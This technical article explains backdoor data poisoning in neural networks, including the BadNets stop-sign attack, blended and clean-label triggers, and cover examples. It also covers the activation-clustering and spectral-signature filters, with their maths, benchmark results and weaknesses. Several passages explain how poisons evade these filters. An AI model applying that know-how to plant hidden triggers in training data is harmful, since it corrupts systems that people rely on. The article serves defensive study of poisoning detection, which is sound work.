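# Detecting poisoned training examples through activation clustering and spectral signatures

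## How backdoor poisoning works and what a data filter looks at

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden association between a pattern in the input, called the trigger, and an answer chosen by an attacker. The network gives that answer when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the training data so that the network learns the association during ordinary training. A data filter defends against this by scoring the training examples and removing the suspicious ones. The owner then trains a new network on the remaining data.

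The usual illustration of a backdoor is the road-sign detector in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers started with a US dataset of 8,612 images sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the copies, labelled them as speed-limit signs and trained a detector on the enlarged set. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images, so a test on ordinary signs would have raised little suspicion. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

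Here the stop signs are the source class (the true class of the doctored inputs) and the speed limit signs are the target class (the label the attacker wants). Each relabelled picture is a poisoned example, and the untouched pictures are clean examples. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total error over the whole training set, and a poisoned example counts toward that total like any other. A large network can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

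Gu and colleagues' trigger is a patch: it overwrites the pixels in one region and leaves the others alone. The other basic kind is the blended trigger, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced. It mixes a pattern $k$, such as a cartoon picture, into the whole of an image $x$:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

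The blend ratio $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A small value makes the pattern hard for a person to notice, and the attacker can use one in the training data and a larger value when triggering the backdoor. On a set of about 600,000 face photographs, 115 blended examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. When the attacker instead pasted a picture of sunglasses onto the faces, 57 examples raised the success rate above 90%.

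### Who controls what

In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the network and gives it to a customer. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call this full control in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. Filtering doesn't help there because no honest party inspects the data before training. Filters apply to partial control, where the attacker supplies some of the data and somebody else trains the network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) adapt the stop-sign attack to this case in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Their attacker can alter a fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but cannot touch the training process or the finished model. Such an attacker might be a dishonest data curator, a crowd worker or anyone who has compromised a source of data. Guo and colleagues add that an attacker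 could put doctored pictures on the internet for people collecting images to pick up.

Researchers make different assumptions about how much this attacker knows. Chen and colleagues (2017) assume the attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor the other training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume the attacker has access to the training data and knows both the architecture and the training algorithm. An attacker who also knows which filter the defender will run is even harder to stop, so tests that use only attackers unaware of the filter are fairly easy to pass.

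The defender holds the whole dataset, trains the network and can inspect anything inside it, but lacks information about the attack. The defender doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what type of poisoning was used, what the trigger is or which class is the target (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *SCR*). In practice, many filters need extra information. The filter by Tran and colleagues takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples as input. The filter by Yang and colleagues needs a small reference set of examples that the defender has verified as clean, 30 per class by default. Chen and colleagues (2018) designed theirs to work without verified data.

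### Wrong labels, right labels and the reach of a trigger

The stop-sign attack is dirty-label poisoning because anyone who looks at a poisoned example can see that the stop sign has the wrong label. A crude check can catch some of these examples. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images in this way. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ranked all the training images by the classifier's error on them. A person who inspected the 300 images with the highest error would have found about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones.

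In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct to a human. Simply adding a trigger to correctly labeled images, such as a sticker on pictures of speed-limit signs, mostly fails because the network can already recognize the sign by its other features and learns little about the sticker. When Turner and colleagues stamped a trigger on a quarter of the target class without changing the labels, the attack passed 50% success for only one choice of class. They then distorted the stamped images slightly, so that the object became harder to recognize and the trigger became the easier cue. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned examples than dirty-label attacks and succeed less often. Clean-label attacks also give a filter less evidence, because the poisoned and clean examples of the target class show the same kind of object.

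Triggers also differ in which inputs they work on. A source-agnostic trigger works on any input, so a sticker on a yield sign would also produce "speed limit", while a source-specific trigger works only on inputs from chosen classes. Source-agnostic attacks are easy to make, even by accident. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) stamped a box-shaped trigger on 200 images from a single class of German traffic signs, 0.5% of the training set, and labeled them as the target class. The trained network assigned 99.6% of triggered images from that class to the target class, but also 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. The all-class rate rose to 67.1% with 2,000 poisoned examples from one class, and to 95.8% with 2,000 spread over ten source classes.

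To limit the trigger's effect to one source class, the attacker also has to train the network on cover examples. These are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, such as yield signs with a sticker that are still labelled as yield signs. When Tang and colleagues used a training set with 2% poisoned examples and 0.1% cover examples, the network assigned 97% of triggered source-class images to the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

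### Representations and the shared procedure

The filters compare a network's representations of the images rather than their pixels, because two ordinary photographs of speed-limit signs already differ from each other far more than a small sticker would change either one. Tran and colleagues tried their method directly on the input images and found the signal too weak to detect. A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The representation of an input is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, usually one near the output. By that stage the network has discarded much of the detail irrelevant to the classification, and the last layer only has to convert the vector into a label.

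Most of the filters follow the same procedure. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, knowing that it may learn the backdoor, and records its representation of every training example. The defender then sorts these representations by label, so a stop sign labelled as a speed limit ends up with the real speed limit signs. Within each class, the filter scores the examples, or divides them into groups, by how far they depart from what is normal for that class. The defender removes the examples that stand out, discards the first network, and trains a new one from scratch on the remaining data.

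The scoring step must identify both the class that contains poisoned examples and the poisoned examples within it. A filter that flags a class with no poisoned examples will discard clean examples without removing any poisoned ones.

### The latent separability assumption

All of this works only if the poisoned examples do stand out. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, gave the assumption its name and a formal statement. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the representation that the network trained on the poisoned data computes for an input $x$. For each class $c$, collect the representations of all training examples $x_i$ whose given label $y_i$ is $c$:

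$$H^c = \{\, f_\theta(x_i) : y_i = c \,\}$$

The latent separability assumption is that $H^t$ consists of two separate clusters for the target class $t$, one clean and one poisoned, while $H^c$ forms a single homogeneous cluster for every other class. A filter built on this assumption tests each $H^c$ for homogeneity, splits the class that fails, and removes the part it classifies as poisoned. The assumption may not hold for an unpoisoned class. For example, the speed-limit class might form two clusters if it contained both daytime and night-time pictures.

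Poisoned examples may separate from clean examples that the network gives the same label because the trigger becomes a dominant signal. A stop sign with a sticker still has all the features of a stop sign, so the network must respond to the sticker very strongly to outweigh them. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies this response because the trigger alone is a strong indicator of the label. The amplified response appears only in the poisoned examples and pushes their representations away from those of the clean ones.

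The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule, "sticker means speed limit", which is unrelated to the shapes and digits it uses to recognize real speed-limit signs. The network is in effect learning two tasks that share an output, and Qi and colleagues see no particular reason why it should represent the inputs of both tasks alike. They treat the two explanations as complementary.

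Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a poisoned sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present. Tang and colleagues pasted their trigger onto random images belonging to none of the classes, and the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class, so it didn't need a traffic sign to make that prediction. In the same experiments, poisoned examples from two different source classes overlapped in representation space but remained apart from the clean examples of the target class. This fits poorly with the suggestion in Chen and colleagues (2018) that the network recognizes the source class and the trigger together. For source-agnostic triggers, the prediction seems to depend almost entirely on the trigger.

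Neither explanation is a proof. Training only requires the last layer to output "speed limit" for both groups, and many arrangements of the representations would satisfy that. The support for the assumption is empirical. It held in early experiments on digits, traffic signs, film reviews and CIFAR-10, but Qi and colleagues later designed poisoned examples that break it. It is still in use. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) explicitly assumes a distance between clean and poisoned class centers in its theory, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) relies on two clusters in representation space for one stage of its defense. However, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech language models, includes an attack whose poisoned examples form no apparent cluster.

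### Measuring a filter

Four numbers describe how well a filter has done. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that it removes, and the false removal rate is the share of clean examples that it removes along with them. The other two come from the network retrained on the filtered data. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class, which Turner and colleagues write as

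$$\Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $T$ adds the trigger and $y$ is the true label. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, a perfectly healthy network with ten equally common classes would show a success rate of about 10%.

A good detection rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate. Qi and colleagues tested Tran and colleagues' filter on two attacks that generate a different trigger for each image, each with 150 poisoned examples. The filter removed 87.8% of the first attack's examples, but the roughly 18 that remained were enough for the attack to succeed 72.4% of the time after retraining. It removed only 63.5% of the second attack's examples, leaving about 55, yet that attack's success rate fell to 1.1%.

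The false removal rate can also mislead, because clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs on which researchers test most of these filters, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose 500 of them are poisoned. A false removal rate of 2% then means discarding 990 clean images, almost two for every poisoned one. If the poisoning is clean-label and all the losses fall on the target class, that class loses more than a fifth of its clean images. Overall accuracy may barely change, and Yang and colleagues report accuracy on the target class separately.

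Guo and colleagues define the poisoning rate, the share of examples that are poisoned, both over the whole training set and within a single class. The 500 poisoned images are 1% of CIFAR-10, but in a clean-label attack they are 10% of the target class. Tran and colleagues describe their 250 mislabelled images as 5% of the chosen label, which is about 0.5% of the whole set. The difference between the two rates grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, poisoning 10% of one class takes only 0.1% of the data. The 57 sunglasses pictures of Chen and colleagues (2017) are about 0.01% of their face photographs, but with 1,283 people in the set, they would make up roughly a tenth of an average person's pictures.

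For a filter that works class by class, the poisoned share of the target class is usually more informative than the poisoned share of the whole dataset, because it shows whether poisoned examples are a minority in that class. One of the clean-label attacks tested by Yang and colleagues poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, which is half of the target class. The poisoned and clean groups are then the same size, so a filter that removes the smaller group can't choose between them.

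## Activation clustering on digits, traffic signs and film reviews

Activation clustering directly applies the latent separability assumption. It divides every class into two clusters and tests whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues (2018) presented it as the first method to find backdoor poison without verified data, and released it in the open-source IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. It is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defense for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data, runs it alongside spectral signatures, the filter by Tran and colleagues. An example is treated as suspicious if either filter flags it.

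### Splitting each class in two

Like most of the filters, activation clustering starts with a network trained on the suspect data and sorts the network's activations by class. Chen and colleagues use activations from the last hidden layer, because earlier layers respond to low-level features that probably have little to do with poison. On handwritten digits, detection improved when they used only that layer. In the paper's text, the activations are sorted by label, but in its pseudocode they are sorted by the network's prediction. For a poisoned example that the network has learned, both are the target class.

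These vectors can be very long, and in many dimensions the distances between points become almost equal, which makes clustering unreliable. The defender therefore reduces each vector to ten numbers by independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data vary as independently as possible. The researchers found that this worked better than the more common principal component analysis, which uses the directions of greatest variance. Six or fourteen components gave roughly the same results as ten.

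The last step is k-means clustering with k = 2. It looks for two clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$, with centers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that minimize the total squared distance between each reduced vector $h$ and the center of its cluster:

$$\min_{C_1,\,C_2}\ \sum_{k=1}^{2}\ \sum_{h\in C_k}\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

The algorithm starts from two provisional centers, assigns every vector to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It always returns two clusters, even for a class without poison, so a split alone does not show that a class is poisoned. The defender needs a further test to decide whether either cluster is poison, and Chen and colleagues propose three.

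### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network on everything except the suspect cluster and then has it classify that cluster. If the cluster consists of stop signs with stickers, the new network has not learned that a sticker means "speed limit", so it should recognize most of them as stop signs. Let $l$ be the number of examples in the cluster that the new network assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The score is

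$$\text{ExRe} = \frac{l}{p}$$

and a score below a threshold, by default 1, marks the cluster as poisoned. Suppose a cluster contains 100 images labelled as speed limits, and the new network classifies 90 of them as stop signs and 5 as speed limits. The score is 5/90, or about 0.06, and the stop sign is the likely source class.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that applying the test to both clusters of $K$ classes means training $2K$ networks, which they consider too slow in practice. The test also relies on poisoned examples being mislabelled. In clean-label poisoning, the excluded images do show the target class, so the new network would probably assign them the label they already have, and the cluster would pass.

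Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes no retraining. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, k-means almost always put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who believes that an attacker can poison at most 20% of a class can therefore treat any cluster smaller than that as poisoned. However, this requires the defender to know the limit.

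The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For an example $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the score for the class is the average over all its examples. It ranges from −1 to 1. Take six points on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, which k-means splits in the middle. The point at 1 has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 11$, so its silhouette is 9.5/11, or 0.86. The average over all six points is 0.87.

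If the points instead lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, k-means still splits them in the middle, and the score is 0.51 even without a gap. A score therefore means little without a comparison. Scores also tend to be lower in higher dimensions, because the distances within and between clusters become more alike. Chen and colleagues recommend finding the normal score from clean, trusted data. If the defender has none, they suggest treating a class as poisoned when its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, and removing the smaller cluster.

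### Results on the three datasets

MNIST is a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each as the next digit, so that a 3 became a "4" and a 9 became a "0". Poisoned examples made up 10% of every class. Clustering the activations separated them from the clean examples with an F1 score of 99.96%. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and is high only if both are high.

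Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an F1 score of 15.80% and an accuracy of 58.61%. Flagging nothing would have been more accurate, since 90% of the examples were clean. With 33% poison, clustering the raw pixels did much better, at 86.38%, but still worse than clustering the activations.

For traffic signs, the researchers repeated the stop-sign attack on images from the LISA dataset, which they sorted into five classes. They added poisoned examples at rates of 15% and 33%, and clustering identified every one without flagging a clean image. For film reviews, they used a small text classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They took positive reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end and labelled them negative. Clustering put all 479 poisoned reviews, about 9% of the negative class, in their own cluster.

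A person can check a suspect cluster before deleting it. Chen and colleagues suggest summarizing an image cluster as a mosaic of thumbnails or an average image, and a text cluster as a list of its main topics. The main topics of the poisoned reviews included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are odd main topics for negative reviews.

The researchers also tested k-means on more varied classes. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, so k-means could have split the class by digit or by source of poison instead of separating poisoned from clean examples. It still separated them with an F1 score of 99.68%. It also perfectly separated the two in a class of warning signs, which ranged from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes and contained poison from both stop signs and speed limit signs.

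Their explanation is that the network had to keep 4s, 5s and 6s apart from the merged class, but never had to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8 once both had the same label. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned examples lay close to clean examples of their source classes. The overlapping poison in Tang and colleagues' experiments suggests that this is not a general rule.

### Removing the backdoor by relabelling

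Chen and colleagues propose repairing the network by relabelling the poisoned examples with their source class and continuing to train on them. This is faster than deleting the poison and training a new network. On MNIST with 33% poison, the repair took 14 epochs (passes through the data) on the relabelled examples alone, while training from scratch took 80 epochs on the full dataset.

On a test set that included triggered images, the network misclassified 31% to 35% of the images in each class before the repair and at most 1.6% afterwards. The method depends on separating poisoned images cleanly from genuine ones and identifying the right source class. Any genuine speed-limit sign in the poisoned cluster would be relabelled as a stop sign, which would do more harm than deleting it by mistake.

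### Weak spots in the measurements

The cluster tests proved harder than the clustering. Chen and colleagues applied them to ten classes, each with and without poison:

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
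| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

No silhouette threshold gets all ten classes right. A threshold of 0.15 flags seven of the poisoned classes and no clean ones. A threshold of 0.10 flags nine poisoned classes but also three clean ones. The warning-sign class scores 0.09 with or without poison, although the paper states that poisoned classes scored consistently higher than the same classes without poison. That class was 30% poisoned, and k-means separated the poison almost perfectly, so poor clustering doesn't explain the low score.

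The size test also has a narrow margin. The poisoned cluster of warning signs makes up 29% of its class, while the smaller cluster in two clean classes makes up 30%. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of backdoors in malware classifiers, the released code treats any cluster below 35% of its class as poisoned, which would flag both clean classes.

Exclusionary reclassification did best, and the researchers recommend it. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, so a threshold of 1 separates them in every class. Some of the printed scores are hard to reconcile with the percentages beside them. For the clean warning signs, the new network classified 100% of the excluded cluster as warning signs, which implies a score of at least 199 even allowing for rounding, but the table gives 5.83. Both scores are above the threshold, so the cluster is judged clean either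 way.

A larger limitation is that at least about 9% of the target class is poisoned in every experiment, and in the main MNIST experiment a tenth of the whole training set is poison. The mislabelled images of Turner and colleagues made up about 2% of one class. On traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor by poisoning 10% of the target class or less, so they had no working attack with less poison to test. The near-perfect results are therefore weak evidence that the method detects small attacks, because k-means may instead split the class along a larger natural division.

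### Whether an attacker could get around it

Chen and colleagues argue that their filter would be hard to evade. The attacker would have to make poisoned examples whose activations resemble those of the target class, without controlling the network's architecture or training settings. An attacker could optimize small distortions to achieve this, but the network might memorize the distorted examples and fail to respond to the trigger in new ones. The attacker could solve that problem by also adding a tailored distortion to every test input, but then could no longer use one sticker on any stop sign.

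The researchers call this a first impression and ask for further work. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the filter. They also assume that matching the target class requires fine control over the activations, but source-specific triggers and the adaptive poisons of Qi and colleagues later got past the filter without it.

### Clean classes that split

Later tests on larger networks found that clean classes can look much more divided than those in the original experiments, where no clean class had a silhouette score above 0.11. Xiang and colleagues trained several standard image-recognition networks on clean CIFAR-10 data and recorded the highest score of any class. It reached 0.52 for a wide version of the ResNet architecture, 0.29 for a compact version, 0.23 for MobileNetV2 and 0.24 for DenseNet, all well above 0.15. Even among six wide networks trained on clean data, the highest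 score varied from 0.35 to about 0.5.

Xiang and colleagues then set the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms and tried 18 attacks with barely visible triggers. On the wide network, the silhouette test missed more than half of them. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also flagged clean data. A defender could use trusted data to find the right threshold for a given network, but the main advantage of activation clustering is that it doesn't require trusted data.

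On the compact network, the clustering itself often failed, even when the researchers gave the filter the target class. Poison made up 9% to 11% of that class, about the same share as in the main MNIST experiment. In one attack, the filter removed 23.0% of the poisoned images and 41.7% of the clean images in the class, and the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time after retraining. The poisoned examples lay close to the clean ones, so k-means probably divided the class along its natural variation. This problem did not arise with the merged digits because the poison there was far enough from the clean images to determine the split.

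Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found similar overlap on networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They searched these normally trained networks for "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that cause consistent misclassification although nobody planted them. They compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained triggered images. The two ranges overlapped, and many of the clean sets had some of the highest scores. The triggered images didn't stand out, as one would expect, because natural backdoors exploit ordinary features. The high scores of the clean sets are a bigger problem for the test, because they don't depend on the type of backdoor.

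Some of the other failures depend on how researchers applied the test. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) gives ten scores between 0.307 and 0.343 for a network trained with 0.4% poison, and concludes that the filter failed because the scores were so similar. A threshold of 0.15 would have flagged all ten, but the study used two principal components instead of ten independent components, which tends to raise the scores. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), a study of network traffic, reports a score of 0.62 for two clusters and 0.73 for three, and takes the higher score for three as a sign that the backdoor was well hidden. Under the original rule, 0.62 would have been a clear sign of poisoning, although it is hard to interpret without a score for clean traffic.

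The size test can also fail on clean data. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, used the test with the 35% cutoff and ten principal components on five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 data that differed only in their random starting point. It flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images in one run, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three.

With a simple patch trigger, the same filter caught 91.6% of the poison when the attacker poisoned 1% of the whole training set, and 96.0% at 5%. At 10% it caught nothing in any of the five runs, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. All the poison went into one class, where it made up about 9%, 33% and 50% of the examples at the three poisoning rates. The filter probably failed at 10% because neither half of an evenly divided class falls below the 35% size cutoff. Tamang did not check whether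 k-means had separated the poison before the size test discarded the result.

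## Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10

Unlike activation clustering, the spectral signatures filter by Tran and colleagues does not test whether a class is poisoned. It gives every example an outlier score and removes a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples from every class, including clean ones. According to Tamang, researchers still widely use the 2018 version as a reference defense.

### The direction in which a class varies most

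A representation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a plane. The projection of a point onto a direction is its position along that direction. The variance of a class along the direction is the average squared distance of its projections from their mean. For any direction $u$ of length 1, this variance is $u^\top \Sigma u$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the class. The direction with the largest variance is the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

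Suppose a class has eight clean examples, two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned examples at (5, 0). The mean of all ten is (1, 0). Subtracting it moves the clean examples to (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the poisoned ones to (4, 0). The variance is 4.4 horizontally and 0.4 vertically, so the top direction is horizontal. The squared projections onto it are 0, 4, 1 and 1 for the clean examples and 16 for the poisoned ones. Without the poisoned examples, the variance would be 0.5 in every direction.

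### Scoring and removing examples

Tran and colleagues apply this calculation to each class of the training set. After the usual first training run, the defender takes the representations $R(x_i)$ of all examples with a given label and subtracts their mean $\hat{R}$. The centered representations form the rows of a matrix $M$, whose top right singular vector $v$ is the direction of greatest variance. The outlier score of an example is its squared projection onto that direction:

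$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Squaring the projection gives a high score to examples far from the mean on either side. The sign can be ignored because it is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid solutions.

The filter removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class is the target. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the defender's upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. The defender then retrains from scratch, as with the other filters. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, the filter removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 discarded images are clean. The procedure doesn't estimate the bound or determine whether the dataset contains any poison.

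### When the top direction points at the poison

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is corrupt. *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, explains that a small group of outliers can substantially shift the mean of well-behaved data only by making the variance unusually large in some direction. That direction then shows where the outliers are.

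Tran and colleagues turn this into a condition under which their filter should work. Let $D$ be the distribution of clean representations in the target class, $W$ the distribution of poisoned ones, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the class. (In the algorithm, the same letter stands for a number of examples.) The whole class then has the distribution $F = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W$, with mean $\mu_F$ and top direction $v$. The two groups are $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if some threshold $t$ satisfies both

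$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| > t\,\big] < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| < t\,\big] < \varepsilon$$

In other words, few clean examples lie beyond the threshold and few poisoned ones lie within it.

The central lemma gives a distance that is large enough for this. Let $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$ be the difference between the two means, and suppose that neither group has a standard deviation above $\sigma$ in any direction. The groups are spectrally separable if

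$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof starts with the covariance of the mixed class. Its mean lies at a distance of $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the poisoned mean. These offsets add $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top$ and $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$ to the covariance, which come to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$ in total:

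$$\Sigma_F = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D$$

In the example with ten points, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the squared distance is 25. The extra term therefore adds 0.16 × 25 = 4 to the horizontal variance, and the spread of the clean examples accounts for the other 0.4.

Next, the top direction has to point roughly along $\Delta$. In the direction of $\Delta$ itself, the variance is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. In the direction of $v$, it is at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2$. Since no direction has more variance than $v$,

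$$\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} \;\ge\; \frac{2}{3}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The second step uses the lemma's condition and $\varepsilon < 1/2$. After projection onto $v$, the two means are still at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart.

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with finite variance, at most a fraction $1/s^2$ of the data lies more than $s$ standard deviations from the mean. Setting $s = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ makes this fraction $\varepsilon$, so all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group lies within $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of its own mean. The projected means are at least twice that far apart, which leaves room for a threshold between them.

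However, the filter measures distance from the mean of the whole class rather than the clean mean. The poison shifts the class mean toward itself, so the relevant gap is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,|\langle v,\Delta\rangle|$. The published proof leaves out the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. This omission matters little when poison is rare. At 10% poison, the same argument works with a constant of about 7.4 instead of 6, and Tran and colleagues describe their choice of constants as somewhat arbitrary. But as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/2, the factor falls to zero because the overall mean moves to the midpoint between the two groups, and both groups have similar outlier scores no matter how far apart they are.

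Tamang's experiments show this failure. Tamang measures the filter by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The filter's AUROC was 0.934 when 1% of the whole training set was poisoned, 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%, where poison made up half of the target class. Part of this decline occurs because Tamang ranks examples within each class but compares them across the whole dataset, so even a perfect within-class ranking would reach only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The first two results are close to those ceilings, while the third is close to guessing.

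### Why rare poison is harder to find

The lemma's condition becomes much stricter as the poisoned share falls:

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance between means that satisfies the lemma | Variance added by a distance of 10σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 9.0σ² |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 4.8σ² |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 1.0σ² |

The last column shows why. Suppose the poisoned and clean means are 10 standard deviations apart. At a 10% share, the poison adds nine times as much variance as the clean examples can have in any direction, so it determines the top direction. At 1%, it adds only about as much variance as the clean examples may have in another direction. The top direction can then reflect an ordinary difference between clean images, in which case the filter removes the most unusual clean images instead of the poison.

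In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the method with a one-pixel trigger. It removed 471 poisoned images when there were 500, but only 103 when there were 250 and none when there were 125. They address this problem by whitening the representations first. A simpler change is to use more than one direction. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) adapts the filter to program code and measures how far each example lies from the mean along the top ten directions together, because the first direction was not always enough.

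Some poisoned examples can remain after filtering even when a class satisfies the definition. With 500 poisoned examples among 5,500, the definition allows up to 454 clean examples beyond the threshold and 45 poisoned ones within it. If those 454 clean examples had the highest scores, removing the top 750 examples would leave 204 poisoned ones. The actual results were much better than this worst case.

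### Results with 250 and 500 poisoned images

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on a ResNet. They used the representations from its second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the output, because the filter removed the most poisoned examples there on average. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned could not choose a layer this way, but the filter also worked on many other late layers.

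The researchers chose four pairs of source and target classes by hand, such as planes labelled as birds, and four at random. The triggers were a single pixel, a small X or a small L. In each run they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in the target class, which they call 5% and 10% poison. The true shares of the enlarged class are 4.8% and 9.1%. They measured attack success on 1,000 test images from the source class with the trigger added. The results for four of the attacks were:

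| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
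| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
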